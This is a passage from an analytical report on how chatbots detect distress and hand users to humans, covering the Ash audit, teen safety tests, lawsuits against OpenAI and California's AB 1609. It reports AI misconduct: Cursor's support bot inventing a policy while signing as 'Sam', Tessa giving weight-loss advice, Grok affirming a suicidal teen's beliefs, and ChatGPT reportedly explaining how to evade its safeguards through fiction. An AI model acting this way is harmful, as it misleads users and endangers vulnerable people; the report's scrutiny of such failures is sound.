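*Beyond Simulations* applied several of these ideas to Ash, a mental-health assistant made by Slingshot AI. Ash has two safeguards for users who may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. Ash can give the details of a crisis line, such as 988 in the US. A separate classifier checks the user's messages and, if it confirms a risk, displays a banner with crisis resources. The researchers counted a failure only if a user at risk received nothing from either safeguard.

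The audit covered 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An LLM judge assessed each conversation four times. Repeating the assessment evens out random variation in the judge's answers but not systematic errors, because all four runs use the same model and instructions. If the judge flagged a conversation and the classifier had not, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled any disagreement.

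| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as involving a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Ash gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 |
| User received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The psychologists confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed, and in 77 of them Ash gave crisis resources anyway. This is good evidence for having two safeguards that work differently. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for things like self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but Ash decoded them and gave crisis resources.

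All three failures concerned self-harm. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but gave no crisis line until two sessions later. In the third, Ash calmed a user who wanted to cut herself but gave her no resources, though it had done so a week earlier and did so again three days later. She left feedback that the urge had gone away. Auditors who count referrals must still record her conversation as a failure, but they would record a success if Ash gave a crisis number to someone who would never call it.

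The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those 800. The methods section defines the failure rate as a share of clinician-confirmed cases, which makes it three in 80, or 3.75%. That figure overstates the rate for the whole service, because those 80 cases are the ones the classifier missed. If everyone the classifier caught was at risk, the rate among flagged users at risk was three in 536, or about 0.6%.

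Under the same assumption, the classifier caught at most 300 of the 345 cases among the conversations the judge flagged in September (87%), and at most 156 of 191 in December (82%). The true shares are probably lower, because the psychologists did not review the classifier's flags and some must have been false alarms. The two months are not directly comparable because the judge's threshold had changed.

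The judge's instructions also determine who counts as at risk. The judge is instructed not to flag "I can't take this anymore" when the user is talking about a relationship, a job or stress. Ruth's remark came after a complaint about fees, so this judge would probably not have flagged it, and no psychologist would have read her chat. The instructions also treat an explicit denial of intent as strong evidence of safety. That is reasonable in many cases, but some people in the Koko trial who denied being in crisis later reported using a crisis service.

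### What the random sample can prove

To check for cases the judge had missed, the researchers gave psychologists a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations, without showing them the judge's or the classifier's decisions. The psychologists found a risk in six. The judge had flagged those six and five others, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involved a risk. We would therefore expect about 200 people at risk in 20,000 conversations, and a failure rate of 0.5% would mean failing 100 of them.

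How often Ash fails someone who is at risk matters more to users, but the sample has only six such cases. The paper's 95% interval for six successes out of six goes down to 54%, so the sample is compatible with a miss rate of up to 46%. (A one-sided limit, like the one behind the rule of three, gives 39%.) Ruling out a miss rate above 5% would take 59 people at risk and no failures. Finding that many through random sampling would mean reading about 5,900 Ash conversations, or about 39,000 at a bank where 0.15% of customers were at risk.

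A miss rate near 46% is unlikely given the rest of the audit, because the judge would have had to miss dozens of failures. The researchers estimate between three and 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations after allowing for the judge's possible misses. That range is too narrow, because a count of three is itself uncertain and could easily come from a service that averages eight failures per 20,000 conversations. The calculation also assumes that the judge detects failures as readily as other cases, but a remark vague enough to get past both of Ash's safeguards may well get past a language model checking for it afterwards.

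The sample also suggests that the classifier performed below its upper limits. If 200 of the 20,000 conversations involved a risk and the classifier missed at least 80, it caught at most 60%. The estimate of 200 is based on only six cases, so the share caught could be much lower or as high as about 80%. Much of Ash's good record is therefore due to the assistant itself, and a bank that added a similar classifier to an ordinary service assistant should not expect the same results.

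Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company helped fund a fifth author's research. The paper describes the failures in detail, but the transcripts are private, so outsiders cannot check the labels. Users who agreed to share their data may also differ from those who refused. The audit excluded sessions with fewer than three messages, so it could not count people who left after the first reply.

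The outcome throughout the audit was a referral. Ash has no staff who join conversations, and the audit did not track whether users contacted anyone. Its results show how reliably an assistant can offer a phone number, which is easier than bringing a trained person into the chat before the user leaves.

### How often users show distress

Any such audit needs a rough estimate of how common distress is. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT, including the 0.15% that served as the base rate for Ruth's bank. It gave them as shares of weekly users and of messages.

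| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. A bank would need the share of conversations to plan its staffing, and neither figure gives that. Someone who has 20 conversations in a week and shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in one of them counts fully towards the 0.15%. The rows also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

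OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low figures considerably, and that later estimates may not be comparable. It does not give error rates for its detection, so nobody outside the company can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. Still, if 0.15% is simply the share of users flagged, the specificity must be at least 99.85%, or false alarms alone would exceed 0.15%. Even at 99.9% specificity, about two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

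The company also estimated that an update to its model had reduced unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use. Without the rate before or after the update, readers can't tell whether it fell from 30% to about 10% or from 3% to about 1%. Clinicians who rated such responses agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so any measured rate depends partly on who rates the responses.

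In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) updated the number of weekly users to more than 900 million but gave no new estimates of distress. By September the company claimed over a billion weekly users. At the 2025 rate, about 1.5 million people a week would be showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but changes in the product and its users could have raised or lowered the rate.

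Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude to look for "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that the assistant will lead users to a distorted view of reality, to value judgements that are not their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Severe forms appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were substantially more common when users discussed personal matters such as relationships. According to Anthropic, the analysis used one week of data from December 2025 and also recorded whether users seemed vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. A person can be in despair without the assistant distorting anything, so the rate of disempowerment potential is a poor measure of how many users need help.

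Anthropic has also tested newer models on real conversations in which older ones had sometimes responded badly. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button, and the new model continued them partway through. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of cases and Opus 4.1 in 36%. The test shows whether a model can recover from a bad start, which matters in long chats. But people who send feedback are not a random sample, and Anthropic says the results do not show how Claude would handle a conversation from the beginning.

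Ash's rate of 1% of conversations is far higher than any of these figures, as expected for a service that people use for their mental health. A bank's rate could be higher or lower than ChatGPT's, because customers have less reason to confide in a bank, but some write because they are in debt. The bank could estimate its own rate by having trained staff label a weighted sample of its chats, which would be a much better basis for planning than another service's rate.

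### Outside tests of live chatbots

People outside a company can't draw a random sample of its conversations, but they can pose as users. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, describes a large test of this kind. The institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to help in more than a quarter of the cases when the testers thought a referral was warranted.

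The testers also checked whether OpenAI alerted parents. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute infers that the system responds more to a user's accumulated history than to the severity of what the user says.

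OpenAI disputes the results, and its spokesperson said that linked accounts can take hours to become active and that most of the testing may have finished before then, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters report. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked long enough but still produced no timely alerts. Even a small sample can be informative here, but how informative depends on the number of active accounts. If 12 active accounts produced no alerts, the chance of an alert on such an account is probably below 22%. If only three were active, it could be as high as 63%. The institute could settle much of the dispute by publishing when it linked each account and when each conversation took place.

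Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports the result per prompt, which may make the system look worse than it is. One alert can cover a whole conversation, so nobody should expect 450 alerts. It would be more useful to know what share of dangerous conversations led to an alert and how long each alert took. In August, before the test, the Youth AI Safety Institute listed the delay and the number of missed alerts among the things the public did not know.

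Outside tests cannot show why an alert failed to arrive. OpenAI's staff review these cases before notifying a parent, so the classifier may have missed the conversation, or the reviewers may have had a backlog or recognised a test. Each cause has a different remedy. The institute also takes money from the makers of some of the products it tests, though it says it keeps full control over its findings.

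Other assistants have done better on referral. Common Sense Media (2026) found in March that Claude gave crisis resources when testers suggested they were in crisis, and continued to do so when the testers pushed back or changed the subject. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported in October on new research in which chatbots recognised distress well but often failed to refer users to help. This is a useful warning for companies that assume detection is the hard part.

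A reply can include a referral and still be harmful. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) had a language model play vulnerable people in conversations with chatbots on their public websites and apps. In one conversation, Grok 4.3 gave a simulated teenage girl with suicidal thoughts two crisis lines but affirmed her harmful beliefs in the same message. An audit like Ash's, which checks only whether resources appeared, would count this as a success. This is a single conversation with a simulated user, but it shows why reviewers should read the whole reply.

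These tests measured referrals and alerts to parents. For customer service, a mystery shopper has to check whether a member of staff joins the chat, how long that takes, and whether that person has seen what the customer wrote. Money and Mental Health tested a bank's chatbot this way, and the bank did well. At 95% confidence, though, one success rules out only failure rates above 95%. Twenty successes in a row would lower that limit to 14%, and 59 would lower it to 5%.

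A more informative test would have all the shoppers ask about the same $35 fee, with a randomly chosen half adding that they can't cope any more. If the bank transferred both groups equally often, the remark would have made no difference. Detecting a rise in transfers from 30% to 60% would take about 42 chats of each kind, which a charity or regulator could manage in a few weeks. Some chats should take place in the evening, when Ruth wrote, and the shoppers should vary how plainly they express distress.

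Such a test would occupy staff whom real customers may need. Shoppers should therefore spread out their chats and say that they are testers as soon as a person responds to the remark. They should also avoid describing immediate danger, since an adviser might call the emergency services.

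## Complaints, court cases and incidents

Customers who complain or sue often describe what went wrong in more detail than an audit could. But a customer who believes a false answer has no reason to complain, so complaint records miss many people like Ruth.

### What bank customers told the regulator

The CFPB based its 2023 report on complaints from the public and a review of the market. The report quotes eight complaints, the oldest from June 2020 and the newest from January 2023.

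One cardholder had a payment due that day. The bank's virtual assistant gave them circular answers, and they expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. Another person received a collection notice for a debt they said they did not owe. The chat kept prompting them to log in, but they had no account. A third had spent two weeks trying to reach someone about a credit report. The automated system showed the report as unfrozen, but a mortgage company could not obtain it.

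Handing the conversation to staff after repeated failures would probably have helped in all three cases. A rule about same-day deadlines would have been better for the cardholder, because each failed attempt used up some of the little time left. The case of the person with no account shows why a company should not require a login to reach staff.

In another complaint, the customer dealt with three agents without getting the problem resolved. The first promised to open a dispute and credit the money within 48 hours. The second confirmed that nobody had opened the dispute and made the same promise, which the bank also broke. The customer wrote the complaint while chatting with the third. These agents may have been people, since the CFPB discusses chatbots together with staff who follow rigid scripts. A reviewer who read only the transcripts would have seen polite agents agreeing to help, so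 the bank would have had to compare the agents' promises with its record of open disputes to find the failure.

The CFPB also cites a 2017 estimate that chatbots save about $0.70 per customer interaction. At that rate, a bank saves $35 on 50 chats, so if more than one chat in 50 wrongly costs a customer a $35 fee, customers lose more than the bank saves, and the bank also keeps the fees.

The bureau suggests that some companies may automate service to increase revenue, because automated systems may be less likely to waive fees. That would matter a great deal to Ruth, but the bureau cites only an article about software that sets rents.

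These complaints, court cases and incidents do not provide a rate. The CFPB estimates that 98 million people used a bank's chatbot in 2022, but it does not say how many complaints mentioned chatbots. It cites a survey in which 78% of people who had used a chatbot needed a person afterwards, which is somewhat higher than the failure rate in Kagan and colleagues' survey.

The report never had legal force, since the bureau wrote that it did not intend to impose any obligations. Its evidence is also dated, since seven of the eight complaints are from before the end of 2022, when most bank chatbots followed fixed rules. A current assistant would interpret the cardholder's request much more accurately, but it might also give a made-up answer that an older one could not have produced.

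The CFPB does not appear to have published a later analysis of chatbot complaints. Its complaint database is public and searchable, so anyone can count the newer complaints that mention chatbots, but a rising count would be hard to interpret. The total number of complaints has increased sharply since 2023, mostly because of disputes about credit reports, and some customers don't know they were writing to a chatbot, so their complaints may not mention one.

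### Wrong answers that nobody caught

A company can fail a customer at several points. It may not detect the problem, for example if no trigger fires when Ruth says she isn't coping. It may detect the problem but not act on it, for example if a trigger fires but her chat sits in a queue overnight. It may also miss a pattern across conversations. Ruth has paid three fees in a month, which a reviewer who reads one chat at a time could easily overlook. A more sensitive trigger would help only with the first of these failures.

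The best-known case about a chatbot's false answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

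Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but the law firm Baker McKenzie warns companies that a chatbot can create real obligations by inventing discounts or policies.

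A trigger that passed bereavement questions to staff could have sent Moffatt to a person, who might have known the rule. Checking the chatbot's reply before sending it would have been more direct, because the reply contradicted the page it linked to. Air Canada also failed to act on the error after detecting it. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot's wording was misleading, but the airline still did not pay.

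A company may bear only a small share of the loss when customers have to claim it back. If 20 passengers each lost C$650.88 to the same false answer and only one went to the tribunal, an order like this one would make the airline pay about 6% of their combined loss. Under the threshold rule, a company that considered only those payments would have little reason to escalate.

Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, had a similar failure in April 2025 that ended without a lawsuit. A user who kept getting logged out when switching computers wrote to customer support. A reply signed "Sam" said that a security policy limited each subscription to one device. The company had no such policy, and Sam was an AI system. Other users saw the reply on Reddit, and some said they were cancelling.

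Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised publicly and said that customers could use Cursor on several machines. He said that a change meant to make logins more secure may have caused the problem, and that the company would label AI replies to support emails.

A trigger based on low confidence would probably not have caught this, since the reply was fluent and gave a plausible reason. The company could have checked the stated policy against a list of real ones. It could also have looked for patterns across conversations, because a sudden rise in customers reporting the same login problem suggests a software fault. Instead, customers found the pattern by talking to each other. Ruth is unlikely to discuss her overdraft on Reddit, so her bank should not rely on customers to find such patterns.

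In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association was closing its human helpline and promoting a chatbot called Tessa. Researchers had written Tessa's replies in advance, and in a trial the chatbot had reduced participants' concerns about weight and shape. In May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tested Tessa and published some of its replies. They included advice on losing weight by cutting calories, which can be dangerous for people with eating disorders. The association took Tessa offline. It said that Cass, the company that ran the software, had added generative AI without the association's knowledge, while Cass said the contract allowed the change.

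Detecting distress would not have prevented the harmful advice, because a calm question about losing weight was enough to produce it. Even if a trigger for handing conversations to staff had worked perfectly, the association would soon have had no helpline staff to take over. The association needed to know that the software had changed and to test it again with the questions its users were most likely to ask, because the results of the trial no longer applied. Maxwell was testing Tessa, so her screenshots show that it gave harmful advice but not that anyone followed it.

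### Raine v. OpenAI

The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death concerns messages that OpenAI's software allegedly flagged. Adam, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* accuses the company of defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

According to the family's figures, which Tech Policy Press reported, OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, an advocacy group's summary, adds that the number of flags increased tenfold while ChatGPT continued the conversation.

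If those figures are right, a failure to detect cannot explain what happened, because even a trigger set to fire only above 90% would have fired 23 times. Counting flags for each user would have given a clearer signal, since one doubtful message may be a song lyric but hundreds over several months are much harder to dismiss. However, the flags are not independent evidence. A classifier that wrongly flags one chapter of a student's novel about suicide will probably wrongly flag the others.

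OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company said in its answer to the court that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people. It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

Both sides' counts could be accurate. If so, an audit that counted only referrals, like Ash's, would have recorded over 100 successes. A referral that someone repeatedly ignores is no longer useful, and a provider could treat each ignored referral as a failure and offer a person after the second or third. In September 2025, however, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI sent suicidal users to hotlines and did not involve the police. OpenAI later introduced the schemes that now let it notify a parent or a chosen contact.

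Information Age quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but give an unsafe answer after many more messages. Tests on single messages cannot detect this problem, and the people who talk to a chatbot for longest may be those with nobody else to talk to.

The family also alleges that OpenAI relaxed its self-harm safeguards in the months before Adam died, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *Time*. If they prove this, the most important failure would be that product decision, and a better trigger would only have limited the damage.

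No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI is liable. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases about ChatGPT and mental health, including this one, according to *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026). The order lets the cases share pretrial work and does not mean the judge found the claims convincing. In October, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported four more suits that the families' lawyers expected to join the coordinated cases.

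### The Tumbler Ridge attack

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. OpenAI had closed the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In her letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI's automated system detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025 and that staff then reviewed it. Staff had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but did not report her to the police because they found no "credible and imminent planning". Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) confirms that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack.

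Victims, their families, the provincial government and the school district have since sued OpenAI. Shannon Bond's 2026 report for the US broadcaster NPR, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, sets out many of the claims and the company's response. The two sides agree on little beyond the flag, the ban and the lack of a police report.

| Question | The plaintiffs' claim | OpenAI's answer |
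|---|---|---|
| What did reviewers conclude in June 2025? | That she posed a credible threat and the company should tell the RCMP | That the account did not meet the threshold for a report |
| Who made the decision? | Officials responsible for public relations overruled the safety team | Public relations played no part, and the official named in the suits was not involved |
| Did OpenAI have a duty to warn? | Yes, like a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone | No, because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist |

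No court has made findings on these points. If the plaintiffs are right about the reviewers, the software and the staff both detected the danger, and the failure was in not acting on their judgement. If OpenAI is right, staff applied the threshold as written, but it was too high, and the company has since lowered it. These failures need different remedies, because lowering the threshold achieves little if senior managers can overrule the staff who apply it.

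The review also seems to have had no option between banning the user and calling the police. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge said the user had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. The ban did not address those problems. A company could offer such a user contact with a trained person, although this user might well have refused.

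She then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company learned of this account only after the police had named her publicly. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Mass Murderer’s Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed*, reports that she had discussed mass murder with ChatGPT since at least December 2024.

OpenAI's defence may also show that the company had another way to find the second account. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company told the court that ChatGPT had turned her down over 1,800 times and suggested professional help over 500 times. OpenAI also described cautious replies after updates in autumn 2025, when the first account was already closed. If many of the refusals came from the second account, OpenAI could have found it by counting refusals, without knowing whose it was.

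Suppose a rule flagged one in every 100,000 of a chatbot's billion users, and ten of those 10,000 accounts belonged to people who would carry out an attack if nobody intervened. Only one flagged account in 1,000 would then belong to an attacker. Reporting every flagged account to the police would be indefensible, but it would be reasonable to have trained staff read the conversations. The accounts that staff judged to be a credible threat would be far more likely to involve a real one, so the dispute over what the reviewers concluded matters a great deal.

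Some conversations would still mislead both software and staff. The Canadian Press cites a report in the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT told a user how to get around its safeguards by presenting a shooting as fiction. A trigger that ignores fiction would miss people who do this, but one that treats all violent fiction as a threat would flag many writers.

The province asserts that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but the call would have come eight months before the attack, and its effect would have depended on what the police found and what they could lawfully do. Lee (2026), a lawyer, writes in the commentary *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that the province's legal theory is new and the obstacles are real.

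In March, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to revisit every message it had flagged in the past year and consider whether to report it (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). A bank could likewise recheck old chats whenever it lowers a threshold. The number of changed decisions would show how much the old threshold had mattered, and some of the customers might still need help.

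The lawsuits are at an early stage. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that in November the company asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41, arguing among other things that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as speech. OpenAI had also argued that British Columbia was a better place for the cases. The plaintiffs replied that under the province's rules some families could recover little more than funeral costs. The choice of court could therefore change how much OpenAI would have to pay if it lost. On 3 December the judge refused to keep all of the chat logs secret, and most became public five days later.

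### What lawsuits leave out

Of these five cases, only Air Canada's has ended with a finding of liability. Anysphere and the eating disorders association admitted that their chatbots had given wrong or harmful answers, and the claims against OpenAI remain unproven.

The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to the number of failures. All 41 of the Tumbler Ridge suits concern one attack. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI on the same day over its statements about safety, but Bernard and Hendrix note that the states used the same lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. The suits therefore don't represent eight independent discoveries. But few people will hire a lawyer over a $35 fee, so the most common harms in customer service rarely appear in court.

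Lawsuits start from cases in which someone was harmed. Adam Raine's account had 377 flags, but his family cannot count the users who had as many and survived. Without that number, nobody can say how much danger 377 flags indicate.

Suppose that, for every 1,000 users with that many flags, one would die within a year without help. A provider that contacted all of them would be right about only one. But if an hour with a trained counsellor cost $100 and prevented one in ten of the deaths, the provider would spend $1 million for each life saved, which is less than governments often spend to save a life by making roads safer. The calculation would be very different if the provider sent the police, because most of the harm would fall on the other 999 people.

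It also assumes that counsellors would prevent one death in ten, which no lawsuit can test. A court can decide whether a company should have acted and, on the balance of the evidence, whether its failure to do so contributed to one person's death, but this does not show how often escalation helps.

### When the alarm is wrong

False alarms lead to fewer lawsuits, but they have also done serious damage. The clearest examples come from other kinds of monitoring, because OpenAI's published count of police referrals does not show how many were unnecessary.

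In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account, as Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in 2022. He lost his email, his phone number and years of family photographs, so an investigator who wanted to tell him about the case could not reach him by phone or email.

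Human review did not prevent this mistake, and the appeal did not correct it. The reviewers saw the pictures but did not know about the doctor. A bank that closes an account because of something a customer wrote could make the same mistake, with worse consequences if the customer's wages go into that account.

Police visits can also go wrong when the company means to help. In 2018 Natasha Singer reported in *The New York Times* on a woman in Ohio whose posts had led Facebook to call the police. She told the officer she was not suicidal, but he said she had to go to hospital, either voluntarily or in custody. Nobody can know whether she was in danger, since people at risk sometimes deny it, as some of the Koko users apparently did. But it is hard for a frightened person to explain herself to a police officer at the door.

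US schools have some of the best figures on how often such alarms are wrong, because many use software to monitor what pupils write. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that one such product in Lawrence, Kansas, raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and that officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nothing of concern. Being right a third of the time is good for rare events, but staff still looked into roughly 800 harmless pieces of writing. In Tennessee, similar software flagged a 13-year-old girl's offensive joke, and the police arrested her. Her mother says the girl spent the night in a cell.

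A correct human review doesn't help if the result doesn't reach the person who acts on it. In October 2025, a camera system at a school near Baltimore wrongly flagged a pupil's bag of crisps as a gun. Security staff checked the alert and cancelled it, but the principal did not see the cancellation and asked for help. Armed officers then handcuffed the 16-year-old. A bank could make a similar mistake if one team clears a flag while another is phoning the customer's emergency contact.

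Fear of a false alarm may be enough to stop people speaking openly. In 2014 the UK charity Samaritans released Samaritans Radar, an app that scanned Twitter posts and emailed its users when someone they followed seemed to be struggling. The people whose posts it scanned had not agreed to this. Some who had mental health problems objected that they could no longer write freely, and the charity suspended the app within two weeks. It would be very hard to measure how many people stopped posting, because unwritten posts leave no record.

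A company that raises false alarms can also fail to act when it should. It might send the police to a teenager who made a joke and overlook a user with hundreds of flags. The harm from a false alarm depends much more on the response than on what triggered it. If Ruth's bank misread her remark and an adviser asked whether she was all right, she might be mildly annoyed, but if it sent a police car, she would probably never tell the bank about money trouble again. The bank should therefore record false alarms as incidents, as it does missed cases, and ask the affected customers what happened to them afterwards.

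## What laws require, and the arguments over them

Several recent laws give customers a right to reach a person, but under most of them the customer has to ask first. California's AB 1609, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works this way. Ruth never asked her bank's assistant for a person, so the law would not have helped her, however clearly she had described her distress.

### What AB 1609 requires

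Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 28 September 2026, along with five others about everyday annoyances such as loud advertisements, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects people whose account address is in California. It covers telephone service as well as chat, so a company cannot avoid it by removing its chatbot.

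During regular business hours, a company must offer a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service. Once a customer asks, the company must make a good-faith effort either to connect them with a member of staff within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. After a member of staff joins, the company must try to keep any single wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests made by email, web form or voicemail, and pharmacies can instead return a call within one business hour.

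The company chooses between the quick connection and the appointment. An April version of the bill left that choice to the customer and required the company to estimate the wait, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). The change matters when a problem is urgent. A company could fully comply by giving the cardholder who complained to the CFPB about a payment due that day an appointment for the next day, even if the delay led to a late fee.

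The way to ask for a human can also be hard to notice. The June version of the bill required the method to be "clear and conspicuous" as well as simple, but the final law requires only that it be simple. A company complies if its system responds to commonly understood commands or spoken requests, so it may not need to show a button. Customers who know to type "agent" will benefit more than those who don't.

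The law probably would not have applied to Ruth even if she had asked, because she wrote late in the evening. It defines regular business hours as the hours when a company customarily maintains customer-service functions, and refers to ten hours a day over five days or eight hours a day over seven. A court would probably reject a customer's argument that a chatbot that answers all night is itself a customer-service function, because that would turn a ten-hour duty into a 24-hour one.

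AB 1609 also prohibits a company from presenting its chatbot as human. If a reasonable person would probably be misled, the company must clearly tell the customer that they are talking to a machine. California already had a law against deceptive bots, but it covered only people who used one with intent to mislead in order to sell something or influence a vote, whereas the new duty does not depend on intent. A company above the revenue threshold would probably need to include this notice in a support reply signed "Sam", like the one that misled Cursor's users.

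Hospitals are exempt when they communicate about care, bills or insurance, and so are credit reporting agencies. Phone and water companies are exempt for services that comply with the state's existing utility rules. The law therefore doesn't cover some of the conversations in which a wrong answer can do the most damage. It also excuses companies that cannot comply because of an emergency or a computer outage, when many worried customers need a person at once.

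Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. It is unclear from the text whether keeping 1,000 customers waiting would be one violation or 1,000, so the maximum could be $5,000 or almost $10 million. A company satisfies the good-faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, which gives it a strong defence. A bank with a sensible staffing plan might therefore not break the law even if a customer waits two hours.

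Prosecutors may bring few cases. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) estimated that enforcement would cost the state's Department of Justice at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if it hired staff, and probably nothing if it did not enforce the law. In the latter case, customers would have a right that they could not enforce themselves and that the state had no money to enforce for them.

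### How five minutes became fifteen

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur announced the bill in January 2026 as a right to human customer service, with a five-minute limit. His office argued in *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026) that automated systems often fail to understand complex or sensitive problems, and that failing to reach a person about housing or health care can have serious consequences. The text introduced in January contained only a statement of intent, and the five-minute limit was added in March.

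District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union that represents customer service workers, sponsored the bill. The union made the same argument about customers and added that chatbots could displace its members. It would benefit from a law that makes companies employ more people, but its account of customers' problems could still be accurate. The Appropriations Committee could not verify how many Californians hold the jobs at risk.

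Legislative analysts mostly supported the case about customers. The Assembly privacy committee cited an Ipsos survey in which 35% of respondents said chatbots solved their problems effectively and 85% said they usually needed a human. The committee warned that customers who can't get past a chatbot could be particularly harmed when the subject is a disputed transaction, a debt, legal rights or health care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) said of chatbots that "everybody hates them". That is an exaggeration, since half of the customers in Gartner's survey said generative AI had made dealing with companies easier.

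The Senate analysis also quoted a company's survey of 594 consumers as evidence that people want human help. In the survey, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. But only 16% of that group, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, said they would wait 11 minutes or longer. If people behave as they said, most would give up before the law's 15-minute limit.

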